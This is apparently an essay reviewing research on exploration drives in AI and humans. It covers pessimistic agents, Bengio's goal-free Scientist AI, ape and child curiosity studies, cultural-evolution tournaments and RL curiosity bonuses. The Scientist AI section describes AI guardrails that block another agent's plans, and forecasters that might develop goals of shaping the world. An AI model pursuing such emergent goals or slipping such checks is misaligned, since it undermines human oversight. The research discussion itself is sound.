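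This agent also has a mentor it can ask for help. It picks a theory of the world and a theory of the mentor at random, weighted by their probabilities. It asks for help if, under these theories, the mentor would do much better than the agent's own plan. It also asks for help when the worst result of every plan is zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that in the long run the agent does at least as well as the mentor and asks less and less often.

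The main safety result is that if an event has never happened, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause it, though the mentor might. The designers don't need to be able to describe the event, but it has to be simple enough for the agent to detect using its theories.

The proof uses an imaginary twin of the real world that is identical until the event happens and worthless from then on. Before the event, no evidence can distinguish the two worlds, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent still considers the twin possible and avoids the event. This agent avoids what is new because it has to allow for hell, whereas the agent in the earlier proof tries everything because it has to check for heaven.

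Cohen and Hutter write that "pessimists respect precedent," but this limits the agent considerably. It doesn't explore, so it depends on the mentor to try anything unprecedented, and the mentor takes the risks. The agent can sometimes do better than the mentor. If the mentor chooses between two buttons by tossing a coin, and one button gives twice the reward, the agent will come to press the better one more than half the time. But it is only guaranteed to match the mentor eventually, with no limit on how long that will take. The full calculation is also feasible only when the agent considers a very simple set of theories.

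It is also hard to tell how much pessimism is enough. Cohen and Hutter show that the chance of the agent causing an unprecedented event is at most (1 − β) / (c × w), where β is the level of pessimism, w is the probability the agent initially gives the true theory, and c is the twin's probability as a fraction of w. If c × w is one in a thousand, 99 per cent pessimism gives a limit of 10, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1. Lowering the limit to one in a hundred requires 99.999 per cent pessimism.

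The result covers unprecedented good events, such as the first cure for a disease, as well as unprecedented disasters. An agent pessimistic enough to avoid both would be poorly suited to open-ended discovery.

### A predictor instead of an agent

The pessimistic agent still pursues reward. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes Scientist AI, a system that pursues nothing. Yoshua Bengio, the lead author, is one of the founders of modern deep learning, and Michael Cohen worked on both papers about exploration and ruin.

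They think that an AI must have intelligence, goals, and the ability to act on the world to be dangerous in the way they fear. Scientist AI would have intelligence but no goals, and it could only state probabilities. LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit where Bengio is scientific director, explains the principle by comparing it to scientific theories, which aim to describe how things are without prescribing how they ought to be.

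The system has two parts. The first, the world model, takes in data and generates theories about what causes what. It bases each theory's probability on how well the theory fits the data and how short it is. Each extra bit (binary digit) in a theory's description halves its starting probability, so a theory ten bits longer starts out 1,024 times less probable. Suppose bees are dying in some region, and the theory that a pesticide is killing them fits the data as well as the theory that a mite is. If the two theories are equally long, the world model gives each a probability of 50 per cent.

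The other part, the inference machine, takes a question and a possible answer and returns the probability that the answer is right, averaged over the theories. For example, someone might ask whether the bees will recover if farmers stop spraying. If the pesticide theory gives a 90 per cent chance of recovery and the mite theory gives 10 per cent, the machine returns 50 per cent. Bengio and colleagues say that ordinary training often produces a system that settles on one theory and gives an overconfident answer.

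Scientist AI is also supposed to separate what people write from what is true. If a beekeeper writes that phone masts are killing the bees, the system treats the sentence as something a person wrote, which may have many explanations, and treats whether phone masts kill bees as a separate question.

The system proposes the experiments that would best distinguish between the theories. Suppose somebody could move hives to a valley without pesticide, where the pesticide theory again predicts recovery with 90 per cent probability and the mite theory with 10 per cent. Choosing between two equally probable theories takes one bit of information, and this experiment would provide about 0.53 bits on average. If both theories gave some other result a 50 per cent chance, that result would be unpredictable, but testing for it would provide no information about which theory is right.

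Bengio and colleagues would train a separate network to propose experiments, favouring the most informative ones. It could train on simulated results by picking an experiment and a theory, simulating the result if that theory were true, and calculating how much the result would change the probabilities of the competing theories. People would then carry out the real experiment and add the data. The system gets no reward for the experiment taking place, so it would lose nothing if people ignored its proposal.

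Scientist AI could also serve as a guardrail that checks what another AI plans to do. Suppose an AI agent has a rule against harming wildlife and plans to treat every hive with a chemical that kills mites. Scientist AI would list the plausible meanings of the rule, some of which might count wild bees near the hives as wildlife. It would estimate the probability that the plan breaks the rule under at least one of those meanings, and block the plan if the probability was above a set limit. Bengio and colleagues would apply the same check to experiments that Scientist AI itself proposes.

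They know that goals might develop anyway. A system that developed the goal of making accurate forecasts might try to make the world more predictable. For example, publishing an election forecast can help bring about the predicted result. So they would train the system on fixed data, give it no reward for anything that happens in the world, and have it keep no memory between questions. Users could also ask it to predict what would happen if nobody saw its answer.

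LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) announced a paper on 2 July in which a team led by Bengio made the proposal more formal, with a mathematical framework for a system that makes honest predictions without pursuing goals. Such a framework does not establish how closely a very large network would follow it. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues wrote that researchers had tried the methods for generating theories only on short theories in particular fields, using networks much smaller than those of leading AI systems.

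### Whether a predictor could discover enough

A system that only answers questions may discover less than one that acts, but answering questions has already been enough for some discoveries. Bengio and colleagues cite protein folding, which a neural network predicts very well without pursuing any goal. Others are automating the whole research process. Vector Institute's *The AI Scientist* (2026) describes an autonomous system of the same name, unrelated to Bengio's similarly named system, that goes from the initial idea to the finished paper. One of its papers passed peer review at a workshop of a machine-learning conference. That is a low bar compared with a major discovery, but the system met it without people running its experiments.

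The wait could matter a great deal. Suppose human staff can run one experiment a week and an automated laboratory can run one an hour, or 52 a year against 8,760. Choosing experiments well would make up for some of the difference. An experiment that splits the remaining theories evenly rules out half of them, so ten such experiments are enough to find the right theory among 1,000. But this works only if the right theory is among those being considered, which depends partly on what somebody notices. Röntgen saw the glow because he was in the room, while Scientist AI would learn of a glow only if a person thought it worth recording.

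Critics could also say that choosing experiments is already a kind of exploration. The experiment generator favours whichever experiment would provide the most information, which is nearly what BayesExp and Inq do when they explore. But those agents carry out the action themselves, while Scientist AI proposes experiments to people who can refuse them. If exploration means acting to learn something, Scientist AI doesn't explore, although the laboratory as a whole does.

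That difference depends on people actually making the decisions. If the staff approve every proposal without reading it, or a robot carries out each one and returns the result, the laboratory as a whole behaves much like a single agent with an exploratory drive. Bengio and colleagues accept that someone could turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do and feeding back the results. People would be strongly tempted to do so because the human step is the slow one. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026), from the British research funding agency ARIA, describes laboratories in which AI systems propose experiments, run them, process the results and start again.

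Competitors will probably build agents whatever Bengio does. His paper cites an estimate that human-level AI would be worth about 10 quadrillion dollars, and says that competition between companies and between countries favours systems that act on their own. Leaving exploratory drives out of one system therefore protects people from that system but not from others. This objection doesn't show that such drives are safe, or that a particular designer should include one.

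The guardrail partly addresses this, since it could check agents that other people build. But it would have to be at least as capable as the agent it checked, so a company would have to run a second system of that quality without getting more work done. Many companies would do that only if a law or treaty required it. Bengio and colleagues agree that technical measures won't be enough, and they hope governments will find it easier to agree on rules if there is a safer way to get many of the same benefits.

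## Did curiosity and rule-breaking shape human intelligence?

People who want machines to explore freely often point to humans, who explored, took risks, broke rules and eventually developed science. This could mean that the human brain evolved as it did because exploring was an advantage, that each child's mind develops through exploring, or that a culture's knowledge grows because some people try new things instead of copying their elders. Any of these claims could be true without the others. People whose brains evolved mainly for copying could still be inquisitive as children, and inquisitive children could grow into adults who never change anything. Whether rule-breaking also mattered is a separate question that needs its own evidence.

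### Curiosity in other apes

Our closest relatives have a good deal of curiosity, which suggests that curiosity isn't what set the human brain apart. *Chimpanzees and children are curious about social interactions* lists lemurs, monkeys and all the great apes among the animals that look for information about where food is hidden. It also reports that more curious orangutans are more likely to learn to solve problems.

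Wild orangutans seldom show how curious they can be. According to *The role of exploration and exploitation in primate communication*, captive orangutans are generally much less afraid of new things than wild ones. *Wild and zoo-housed orangutans differ in how they explore objects* (Laumer, Kansal and colleagues, 2025) covers about 12,000 occasions when 51 Sumatran orangutans, some wild and some in zoos, handled and inspected something. The zoo orangutans explored more often and, as a group, used 123 different actions, compared with 63 in the wild. Thirteen of the zoo group's actions involved tools, compared with three of the wild group's. Zoos supply toys and puzzles, which explains part of the difference, but the zoo orangutans also did more with natural objects that both groups had.

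A zoo orangutan has food brought to it and often has both hands free because it spends more time on the ground, but these may not be the main reasons for its curiosity. *Captivity and habituation to humans raise curiosity in vervet monkeys* compared captive monkeys with wild ones that were used to people and wild ones that were not. Both wild groups faced similar dangers, yet the monkeys used to people responded more positively to unfamiliar items. The researchers concluded that familiarity with humans and their belongings mattered more than safety or spare time. For orangutans, the company of other orangutans also seems to matter. *Ecological, social, and intrinsic factors affecting wild orangutans’ curiosity* describes wild orangutans' exploration as socially induced, both in the moment and as they grow up.

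An ape's surroundings can greatly change how much it explores, with no change in its genes. Some of the difference in exploration between humans and wild apes may therefore come from the safety and company of human life rather than from a stronger inherited drive. Curiosity and free time are not enough to build up a technology, since none of the zoo orangutans has started to do so, but curiosity could still have been one of several things our ancestors needed.

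### Genes, migration and sea crossings

A more direct version of the evolutionary claim involves the gene DRD4, which carries the instructions for a receptor for dopamine, a chemical that brain cells use in motivation and reward. One stretch of the gene repeats between 2 and 11 times, depending on the version. Some researchers have linked the seven-repeat version to novelty seeking and have argued that it is more common in populations whose ancestors migrated furthest. On this account, restless people were more likely to migrate, and they passed the trait on to their descendants.

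Other researchers have disputed the genetic evidence. *Molecular Signatures of Natural Selection for Polymorphic Genes*, a review, describes the original case for selection. The seven-repeat version made up 19 per cent of the copies in a worldwide sample and usually had the same surrounding DNA. Reproduction gradually shuffles the DNA around a gene, so a common version that still has its original surrounding DNA has probably spread fast. The team that found this pattern proposed that the version arose within the last 50,000 years and that natural selection favoured it. The review adds that more recent studies have not supported this proposal. One paper disputing selection is *No Evidence for Strong Recent Positive Selection Favoring the 7 Repeat Allele*, which also mentions conflicting results on the link with novelty seeking.

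Chance can also create a link between a gene and migration. Suppose a band of 20 people, who have 40 copies of the gene between them, leaves a population in which 19 per cent of copies are the seven-repeat version. By chance alone, the share in the band will typically be about 6 percentage points higher or lower, and a long migration involves many such departures. *A common copy-number variant within SIRPB1 correlates with human Out-of-Africa migration* tries to correct for this and reports that a variant of a different gene still correlates with the route out of Africa. Its argument about personality rests partly on evidence that extraverts today are more likely to intend to migrate. No one knows whether the same was true 60,000 years ago.

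Even if the DRD4 story were right, it would explain human intelligence poorly. Most people carry no copy of the seven-repeat version, and it is very rare in East Asia, where people invented paper, gunpowder and the magnetic compass.

Early sea crossings are weaker evidence of a bold species than they seem. People had probably reached Australia by about 50,000 years ago, which meant crossing open water even when the seas were at their lowest. They must have had some kind of craft, and a fair number of them probably made the trip, since they founded a lasting population. But the crossing doesn't show whether they were curious, hungry or running from their neighbours. Arrival doesn't even prove that they meant to cross, since the ancestors of South America's monkeys probably crossed the Atlantic on floating vegetation. The people who set out and drowned left no trace, so we can't tell from the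 survivors whether the attempt was worth the risk.

### Why human childhood is so long

The evidence on childhood is better, because researchers can do experiments. Gopnik (2020), in *Childhood as a solution to explore–exploit tensions*, starts from how much support human children need. Chimpanzees produce as much food as they eat by about age 7, while children in foraging societies take until at least 15. At age four, a child's brain uses more than 60 per cent of the calories the body burns at rest, compared with around 20 per cent in an adult. Parents, older siblings and grandmothers have to provide the food that children can't produce themselves.

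Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at Berkeley, thinks that providing for children gives them a period to explore. A child can spend the day testing what floats because other people find her food, and as an adult she will use what she learned. Societies can also divide exploring and using discoveries between people, as honeybees do with scouts and workers, but then some people may live off the discoveries of others without making any. Childhood avoids this problem because a child and the adult she becomes have the same interests.

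Gopnik compares growing up to simulated annealing, a method for searching a large set of possible solutions. The program starts by jumping almost at random, accepting many changes for the worse, then gradually accepts fewer of them until it settles on a solution. A program that accepted only improvements from the start might get stuck on a solution that is better than those nearby but worse than others farther away, much as Lehman and Stanley's robots got stuck in the dead end near the exit. The early jumps give the program a chance of landing near a better solution, which it can then reach as it becomes more selective.

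Among birds, mammals and even insects, species with a longer youth and more parental care also tend to have relatively larger brains and to rely more on learning. Chickens are competent soon after hatching and grow up quickly, while New Caledonian crows spend an exceptionally long time as fledglings, exploring the objects they will later use as tools. These comparisons are valuable because they don't depend on a single species, but they leave other explanations open, as Gopnik acknowledges. A big brain might take longer to grow, or children might need the years to learn adult skills such as hunting from their elders.

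### Children who learned more than adults

In *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults in an approach-avoid task*, Liquin and Gopnik (2022) gave children and adults a game in which caution leads to a false belief. The game had 16 blocks, each with spots or stripes in black or white. Some blocks were "zaffs", which made a machine show a happy face. The player saw one block at a time and chose whether to put it on the machine. A zaff won one star, or one sticker for the children, and any other block lost two. A player who put a block aside won and lost nothing, and did not find out whether it was a zaff.

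In one version, every block was a zaff except the white striped ones. A player who loses two stars on a white striped block may decide that all white blocks are bad, or all striped ones. She then avoids some blocks that would have won her stars, so she never discovers her mistake. Liquin and Gopnik call this a learning trap, but a player can get out of it by trying one more block, which isn't true of the traps in Cohen's theorem.

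| | 42 adults | 64 children aged 4 to 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of zaffs tried | 59% | 84% |
| Gave the true rule afterwards | 10% | 70% |
| Applied it to blocks of a new colour | 5% | 25% |
| Average final score | 9.64 | 9.41 |

The 70 per cent figure overstates the children's success, because Liquin and Gopnik left out another 31 children whose answers contradicted what they had seen during the game. Those children can't have given the true rule, so the share among all 95 was about 47 per cent, still well above the adults' 10 per cent. In a later study in the same paper, they used the same criteria for both groups, and the children again explored more and learned more.

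The children's extra knowledge did not earn them a higher score. Everyone started with 4 points, so a player who tried every block would win 12, lose 8 and finish with 8. A player who followed the wrong rule from the first block would finish with 12. Knowing the true rule instead of the wrong one adds only one point for every four blocks, so 16 blocks are too few for exploring to raise the score much. In a game of several hundred blocks, the explorers would have scored much higher than the others. Exploring makes more sense for children, who have most of their lives left to use what they learn.

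Liquin and Gopnik also investigated why the children explored more. Both groups expected a block that resembled one with a penalty to carry a penalty too, but the children were more willing to try it anyway. Adults given the kind of evidence children had collected learned like children, and vice versa. So the groups differed mainly in what they were willing to try, not in how they reasoned about the results. This looks a lot like an exploratory drive, although some of the children may just have liked making the machine light up.

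Children can also be more open to unlikely ideas. In another of Gopnik's experiments, a machine needed either the right block or the right combination of blocks on it to light up. Children and adults both at first thought single blocks were the more likely explanation. After seeing evidence for combinations, the children were substantially better than the adults at choosing the right ones. Her group found the same pattern among low-income families in Peru.

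Children's exploration compares less favorably in other experiments. The Association for Psychological Science's *Children's Preference for Learning Could Help Create Curious AI* describes a game at a Berlin museum in which players had 25 clicks to find rewards hidden in clusters. Children spread their clicks over more tiles, but adults scored higher because they searched near rewards they had already found. *Computational Approaches Reveal Developmental Shifts in Exploratory Play* cites findings that older children explored objects more broadly than younger ones, who tended to repeat themselves. *Novelty and uncertainty differentially drive exploration across development* states that children generally explore more than adults, but that the cause of this change with age is still unclear.

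Children don't explore everything equally, either. *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty* found that four-year-olds preferred the activities from which they could learn most, much as Oudeyer's robot puppies did. Children seem to explore more than adults, and it helps them learn things that adults miss, but using what they learn is harder for them. Young children are better than older children at imagining new uses for a tool, but adults are better at making a new tool that works.

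### Copying and the growth of culture

Children are also keen copiers, and sometimes copy even steps that do nothing, which psychologists call over-imitation. Whiten, Allan and colleagues (2016), in *Social Learning in the Real-World*, disguised a puzzle box as an ordinary exhibit at Edinburgh Zoo. As a visitor approached, a researcher posing as another visitor got a reward out of the box, using some plainly unnecessary actions. Most of the people who watched, adults as well as children, then included every unnecessary action when they tried the box. Nobody had asked them to copy, and they didn't know they were in an experiment.

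Over-imitation may be more sensible than it looks, because an extra tap takes a second, while leaving out a step that matters could mean losing the reward. Gopnik thinks it reflects children's guesses about what they are watching. They over-imitate more when the action could be a ritual or the demonstrator seems to be teaching them, and less when the action looks accidental. She also suggests that copying a range of people might widen the options a child considers, though she says this needs further study.

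Rendell and colleagues (2010), in *Why Copy Others?*, tested copying against trial and error in a computer tournament with a first prize of 10,000 euros. Entrants submitted strategies for simulated creatures living in a world with 100 possible behaviours, most of which paid little and a few of which paid a lot. The payoffs changed from time to time. Each round, a creature could do one of three things:

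- **Innovate:** learn a new behaviour at random, along with exactly what it pays.
- **Observe:** copy a behaviour that another creature is using, with some risk of error.
- **Exploit:** use a behaviour it already knows and collect the payoff.

Each creature had a 1 in 50 chance of dying each round, and those with higher average payoffs were more likely to produce the replacements. Copying and innovating each took one turn. Among the 104 entries, the most successful did nearly all their learning by copying, though most theorists had expected the best strategies to mix the two. When the organizers altered the winner, discountmachine, so that it could learn only by innovating, it came last among the finalists.

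Copying worked because creatures tend to use the best behaviour they know. In a simplified version of the game, suppose the average behaviour is worth 10, with the same sort of lopsided spread. A creature that innovates gets a behaviour worth 10 on average, while one that copies the best of another creature's five behaviours gets 10 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5), or about 23. The copied creature has already explored and discarded the failures. This advantage was so large that copying won even though more than half of the copying attempts in the first stage taught the copier nothing new.

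Discountmachine also gave older information less weight. If a behaviour had a payoff of w when the creature learned it i rounds ago, the average payoff across behaviours is m, and each payoff has a chance p of changing per round, the strategy estimated the current payoff as w(1 − p)ⁱ + m(1 − (1 − p)ⁱ). With p at 5 per cent and an average payoff of 4, a behaviour that had a payoff of 20 ten rounds ago has an estimated payoff of about 13.6. The strategy used these estimates to choose between learning and using a behaviour the creature already knew.

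The heavy copiers took over, but a population made up only of them earned less per creature than populations using some of the losing strategies, because copiers need others to find good behaviours first. When every creature only copied, new behaviours could enter the population only through copying mistakes, and payoffs fell when the organizers removed the kind of mistake that introduced new behaviours.

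The first tournament didn't allow behaviours to improve over time, as real technology does. Miu, Rendell and colleagues (2024), in *The refinement paradox and cumulative cultural evolution*, ran a second one with 51 entries, in which a creature could also spend a turn improving a behaviour it knew. Highly improved behaviours made everyone in a population better off, but improving them did not generally benefit the creature that did it, since others could copy the result. The winning strategy improved a behaviour only when the expected return was good, and stopped once the behaviours around it were highly improved. At that stage, a creature that copied one behaviour and used it for the rest of its life could outcompete the clever strategies.

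This gives an exploratory drive a possible role in culture. If improvements benefit the group more than the improver, people who enjoy improving things will make improvements that people weighing only their own gain would not. We can't tell from the tournament whether this happened, because Miu and colleagues did not model a taste for novelty, cooperation among innovators, or rewards such as patents. In their model, natural selection would usually work against individuals who improved things for enjoyment.

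People don't behave quite like the winning programs. According to *Higher frequency of social learning in China than in the West*, several research groups have found that people in experiments copy others less than would benefit them most. In an online quiz described in *The emergence and adaptive use of prestige*, 68 of 225 participants never copied anyone, and only 19 copied on more than half of the 100 questions. When participants could see who was doing well, those who copied more tended to score higher. Those who rarely copied may have enjoyed working out the answers themselves, or they may not have trusted strangers.

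### Deutsch's account of prehistory

Deutsch argues that human brains evolved for copying, not innovation. His argument starts with how little our ancestors' way of life changed over hundreds of thousands of years, even though they had clothes and campfires before our subspecies existed. Improvements came so slowly that in a typical generation nobody benefited from one, so natural selection couldn't have favoured the ability to innovate for the improvements it produced.

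Deutsch also suggests why creative people invented so little. Children must have been full of ideas and criticism, he argues, or they could not have learned to speak. So adults must have trained children to feel "dread and revulsion at any novel behavior", and those children grew up and did the same to their own. Deutsch thinks this cruelty was worse than the disease and hunger of the time.

The argument about selection has a gap, because archaeologists can find stone tools but not the solution to a quarrel or a good guess about where to dig for water in a dry year. People could have gained a great deal from improvising even if none of their solutions lasted long enough to count as progress. Exploration also has a larger role in Deutsch's account than it first seems. If copying requires guesswork, as he argues, a brain built for copying would already be exploring ideas. That is a little doubtful,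 since the visitors at Edinburgh Zoo copied actions that had no purpose, though perhaps they guessed that there was one.

Deutsch infers the cruelty almost entirely from the lack of change, but Miu and colleagues offer a gentler explanation. If improving a tool takes time and neighbours can copy the result without that effort, people may leave their tools alone without being forced to. Small populations would also slow change. Deutsch answers that population has never been the biggest factor, since ancient Athens outdid a far more populous world. That is fair, but Athens had writing and foreign trade, which a band of foragers lacked.

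*Social learning and memory* reports a consistent finding that copying is most useful in stable conditions and that faster change calls for more innovation. But in Rendell's tournament, the innovate-only version of discountmachine could establish itself against the original only when each payoff had a 50 per cent chance of changing every round. Culture seems to need both copying and innovation, but it may need surprisingly few innovators.

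### Rule-breaking

Very little of this evidence is about breaking rules. An adult invited the children to put any block they liked on the machine, and the orangutans had no rules to break. These studies are about going beyond the limits of knowledge and ability, so they can't show that human intelligence also required breaking rules.

Gopnik describes adolescence as a period of renewed exploration, risk-taking and learning, especially about other people. In one study, her group asked participants of different ages to explain why characters in a story acted as they did. Adolescents were more likely than younger schoolchildren or adults to accept an unlikely explanation when the evidence supported it. When the task involved a physical machine instead, they were as closed to unlikely explanations as adults. This suggests that adolescents are unusually open-minded about social life, but not that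 breaking rules makes them so. Taking risks also doesn't require breaking rules, since a girl can take up rock climbing with her parents' permission.

Some innovators did break rules. In 1984 the Australian doctor Barry Marshall drank a culture of bacteria to show that they inflame the stomach. He saved time by not asking his hospital's ethics committee, and he risked his own health rather than someone else's. He later shared a Nobel Prize. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of embryos that became babies. He went to prison, and other scientists seem to have learned little from his experiment that they couldn't have learned in a permitted way.

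Stories like Marshall's can't show that rule-breakers discover more. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 researchers habitually break rules and 9,000 don't, and that 1 in 100 of each group makes a major discovery. Ten rule-breakers would then make major discoveries, enough to supply plenty of such stories, even though breaking rules made no difference. Few biographies cover rule-breakers who discovered nothing, but a fair test would have to count them too.

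Deutsch's history suggests when rule-breaking would matter. In a society that punishes any new behaviour, every innovation breaks a rule, so progress needs either rule-breakers or different rules. In a society that pays people to question accepted theories, a physicist can be promoted for overturning her field. He credits the Enlightenment with ending the long stasis, and much of what changed then was what people were allowed to say. If that is right, the human record supports letting people criticize and experiment much more than it supports breaking rules that exist to prevent harm.

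### Humans as a model for machines

The childhood evidence suggests that a learner does well to explore widely at first and become more selective later. But children explore under protection. Young rats will approach a signal that leads to an electric shock rather than an uninformative one, especially when their mother is there. Gopnik reports a similar effect of a parent's presence in human preschoolers. The nearest equivalent for a machine would be early training where its mistakes do little damage, which is quite different from letting a finished system explore freely.

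Human explorers also have natural limits. A person can be in only one place at a time, gets tired, depends on neighbours who may object, and eventually dies. If someone dies from eating an unknown mushroom, others learn to avoid it. The benefits of human curiosity may have outweighed its harms partly because each person could do so little damage. Software, however, can run as thousands of copies, so a harmful behaviour could appear in all of them at once.

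The roboticist Alexander Stoytchev told proto.life that there is no example in nature of an intelligent system that skipped a developmental period. That is true as far as anyone knows, and the crows and butterflies make it likely that the link between long youth and learning is not just an accident of human evolution. But only humans have unambiguously produced open-ended culture. Large brains, language, long childhoods and helpful grandmothers all emerged within a relatively short time, and Gopnik treats exploration as one contributor among several. Our history shows that a species with an exploratory drive can make discoveries without an obvious end, but a single case can't show that a mind without the drive would have failed.

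## Do learning systems need a built-in reward for exploring?

Engineers can train a learning program twice on the same task, once with an extra reward for exploring and once without, to see what difference the reward makes. Nobody can test a child's curiosity this way. In some video games the extra reward has raised a program's score from zero to a good one, while in others it has made no difference or made the program perform worse. Researchers have also trained programs that explore without any such reward.

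### How a curiosity bonus works

An ordinary reinforcement learner learns only from the rewards of its task, which is a problem when those rewards are rare. In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player searches an underground temple for keys and treasure. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) note in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* that a program pressing buttons at random finds the first key once every few hundred thousand steps and leaves the first room once every few million.

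An intrinsic reward gives the program something to learn from in the meantime. Engineers add it to the reward for the task:

total reward = task reward + w × bonus

The weight w sets how much the bonus for exploring counts. In some experiments in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018), w was 0.01, so a bonus of 10 counted as much as a tenth of a point in the game.

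Engineers can measure the bonus in several ways. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, used the program's error in predicting what its own action would lead to:

bonus = (η/2) × ‖φ̂ − φ‖²

Here φ is a list of numbers that summarises the next screen, φ̂ is the program's prediction of that list, the double bars stand for the distance between the two, and η is a scaling factor. One of their tests was a maze of nine rooms from the shooting game *Doom*, where the only task reward was 1 point for finding a vest. A single training step there goes roughly as follows, with invented numbers and a summary of two numbers instead of the real 288:

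1. The agent sees a corridor and steps forward. Its prediction network expects the next screen's summary to be (0.2, 0.5).
2. The next screen appears, and its summary is (0.8, 1.3). The squared distance is 0.6² + 0.8² = 1, so with η at 1 the bonus is 0.5.
3. The agent hasn't found the vest, so the task reward is 0 and the bonus is all it gets. Training makes stepping forward in that corridor a little more likely.
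4. The prediction network adjusts to what it has just seen. The next time, it predicts (0.5, 0.9). The squared distance is now 0.25 and the bonus is 0.125.

The corridor is worth less on each visit, so the agent has to go somewhere else to keep collecting bonuses.

Burda and colleagues replaced the prediction with an arbitrary puzzle. They took a neural network with random settings, never trained it, and let it turn each screen x into a meaningless list of numbers, f(x). A second network, f̂, learned to imitate the first on the screens the agent had seen:

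bonus = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

The second network imitates the first well on familiar screens and badly on unfamiliar ones, so its error measures how new a screen is. The first network's outputs can be arbitrary, as long as the same screen always produces the same output.

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a different measure in 1991, and Oudeyer's robot puppies used a version of it. It rewards learning progress, the amount by which a prediction improves:

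bonus = error before learning − error after learning

In the corridor, that would be 0.5 − 0.125, or 0.375. This is arguably the closest of the three to what people mean by curiosity, because it rewards learning and not just surprise. It is also the hardest to compute. Pathak and colleagues wrote in 2017 that nobody knew a practical way to compute it, and Burda and colleagues said the existing methods required a lot of computation and were difficult to scale up.

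### What the bonus did in games

In the *Doom* maze, when the agent started 270 steps from the vest, it always learned to find the vest with the bonus and never without it. From 350 steps away, agents with the bonus still achieved a perfect score in about two-thirds of runs. Pathak and colleagues also tried giving the agent random numbers as its bonus, and none of those agents reached the vest. The bonus therefore had to depend on what the agent found, because just disrupting the agent's habits wasn't enough. The researchers ran each version only three times, but the gap is too large to be explained by luck alone.

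Burda and colleagues compared the random-network bonus with a prediction-error bonus, and with no bonus, on six Atari games known for rare rewards:

| Average final score | No bonus | Random-network bonus | Prediction-error bonus | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitar | 3,426 | 3,906 | 3,371 | 3,351 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,497 | 8,152 | 400 | 4,753 |
| Pitfall! | 0 | −3 | 0 | 6,464 |
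| Private Eye | 105 | 8,666 | 33 | 69,571 |
| Solaris | 3,387 | 3,282 | 3,246 | 12,327 |
| Venture | 0 | 1,859 | 1,712 | 1,188 |

The random-network bonus helped a lot in three games and hardly at all in the others. In *Gravitar*, the agent without a bonus already beat the average human, so it had little trouble finding rewards. In *Pitfall!*, the agent found no positive rewards with either bonus.

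On *Montezuma's Revenge*, the best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level but rarely finished it. The last room is behind two locked doors, and the level has four keys and six doors. An agent that uses its keys on the first doors it finds gets points immediately but has no keys left for the last two. The exploration bonus encouraged the agent to try things nearby, but it was too small to offset the points the agent lost by saving keys. Burda and colleagues concluded that their method could not handle exploration that requires a long, coordinated plan.

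The agent also sought out danger. Once it had collected all the points it could reliably get, it often jumped back and forth over a rolling skull or moved in and out of laser gates, where a mistake meant only losing a life in the game. Burda and colleagues suggest that dangerous situations stayed novel because they were hard to reach, so the agent had seen few of them.

A program can learn to play games from curiosity alone, without any reward for playing well. The *Large-Scale Study* tested agents in 54 simulated environments, 48 of them Atari games. The agents received only a prediction-error bonus, yet with the better kind of screen summary they scored more points than random play in 75 per cent of the Atari games. In *Breakout*, where a ball knocks bricks out of a wall, each hit makes the pattern of bricks more complicated, while losing brings back the original wall, which the agent can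 already predict. The agent therefore learned to keep the ball in play. When two curious agents played each other at *Pong*, their rallies eventually became so long that they broke the software running the game.

These results probably make curiosity look more useful than it generally is. Burda and colleagues point out that game designers place rewards where players will come across new things, to keep them interested. Nobody has arranged rewards that way in a maze of filing cabinets. Even among the games there were exceptions, such as *Ice Hockey*, in which a curious agent could do worse than one acting at random.

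A program that learns only from curiosity can also lose skills it already has. Pathak and colleagues trained an agent this way on the first level of *Super Mario Bros.*, then let it continue training on the third. It covered an average distance of 319 before the extra training and 98 after. The agent couldn't get past one point in the third level. Once it could predict everything before that point, its curiosity reward fell almost to zero and its behaviour gradually deteriorated, which the researchers compare to boredom.

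A later bonus, *BYOL-Explore* (2022), beat both Pathak's method and the random-network bonus on the ten Atari games where exploring is hardest. It uses the same prediction error to train the agent's model of the world and to reward the agent for exploring.

### The random television

A well-known weakness of a prediction-error bonus is that an agent can collect it forever without learning anything. Researchers illustrate this with a television. Suppose the television in the *Doom* corridor shows one of two pictures at random, with summaries (0, 0) and (2, 0). The best possible prediction is halfway between them, at (1, 0). It is always off by 1, so the bonus is always 0.5. The agent got the same bonus for its first step into the corridor, but this one never fades, however long the agent watches.

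A bonus for learning progress would avoid this, because the prediction never improves and so the bonus is zero. The random-network bonus avoids it because it depends on how familiar the current picture is, not on predicting the next one. Both pictures soon become familiar, so the bonus shrinks.

Pathak and colleagues tried to keep irrelevant movement from inflating the prediction-error bonus by changing the summary. They trained the network that produces the summary to work out which action the agent had taken from the screens before and after it. Leaves moving in the wind don't help with that task, so the training doesn't push the network to include them. When they filled 40 per cent of the screen with random noise, this agent still found the vest every time, while a version that predicted the raw picture struggled.

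This protection works only against noise the agent can't influence. In the *Large-Scale Study*, Burda and colleagues put a television in a maze and gave the agent a button that switched it to a random channel. Because the agent's own action caused the noise, the summary could not leave it out. The television drastically slowed learning, although some agents learned to reach the goal reliably after long enough training.

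The same thing happened by accident in *Montezuma's Revenge*, in a version that sometimes repeats the player's last action at random. The agent with the prediction-error bonus ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. It couldn't predict whether one more step at the doorway would carry it through, so the doorway, like the television, kept earning it the bonus. It scored 400 points, while an agent with no bonus scored 2,497.

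### Remembering the way back

Bonuses also don't record where an agent stopped exploring. An agent may explore part of one passage, use up most of the bonus there, and then drift into a second. If it later returns to the first, little bonus is left to lead it to the unexplored part at the far end.

Adrien Ecoffet and colleagues, including Lehman and Stanley from the novelty search experiments, designed Go-Explore to fix this. The program keeps an archive of the places it has reached and how it got to each one. It picks a place from the archive, returns there without exploring on the way, and then tries random actions. If it reaches somewhere new, it adds that place to the archive. On *Montezuma's Revenge*, Go-Explore far outscored the methods that relied on a bonus.

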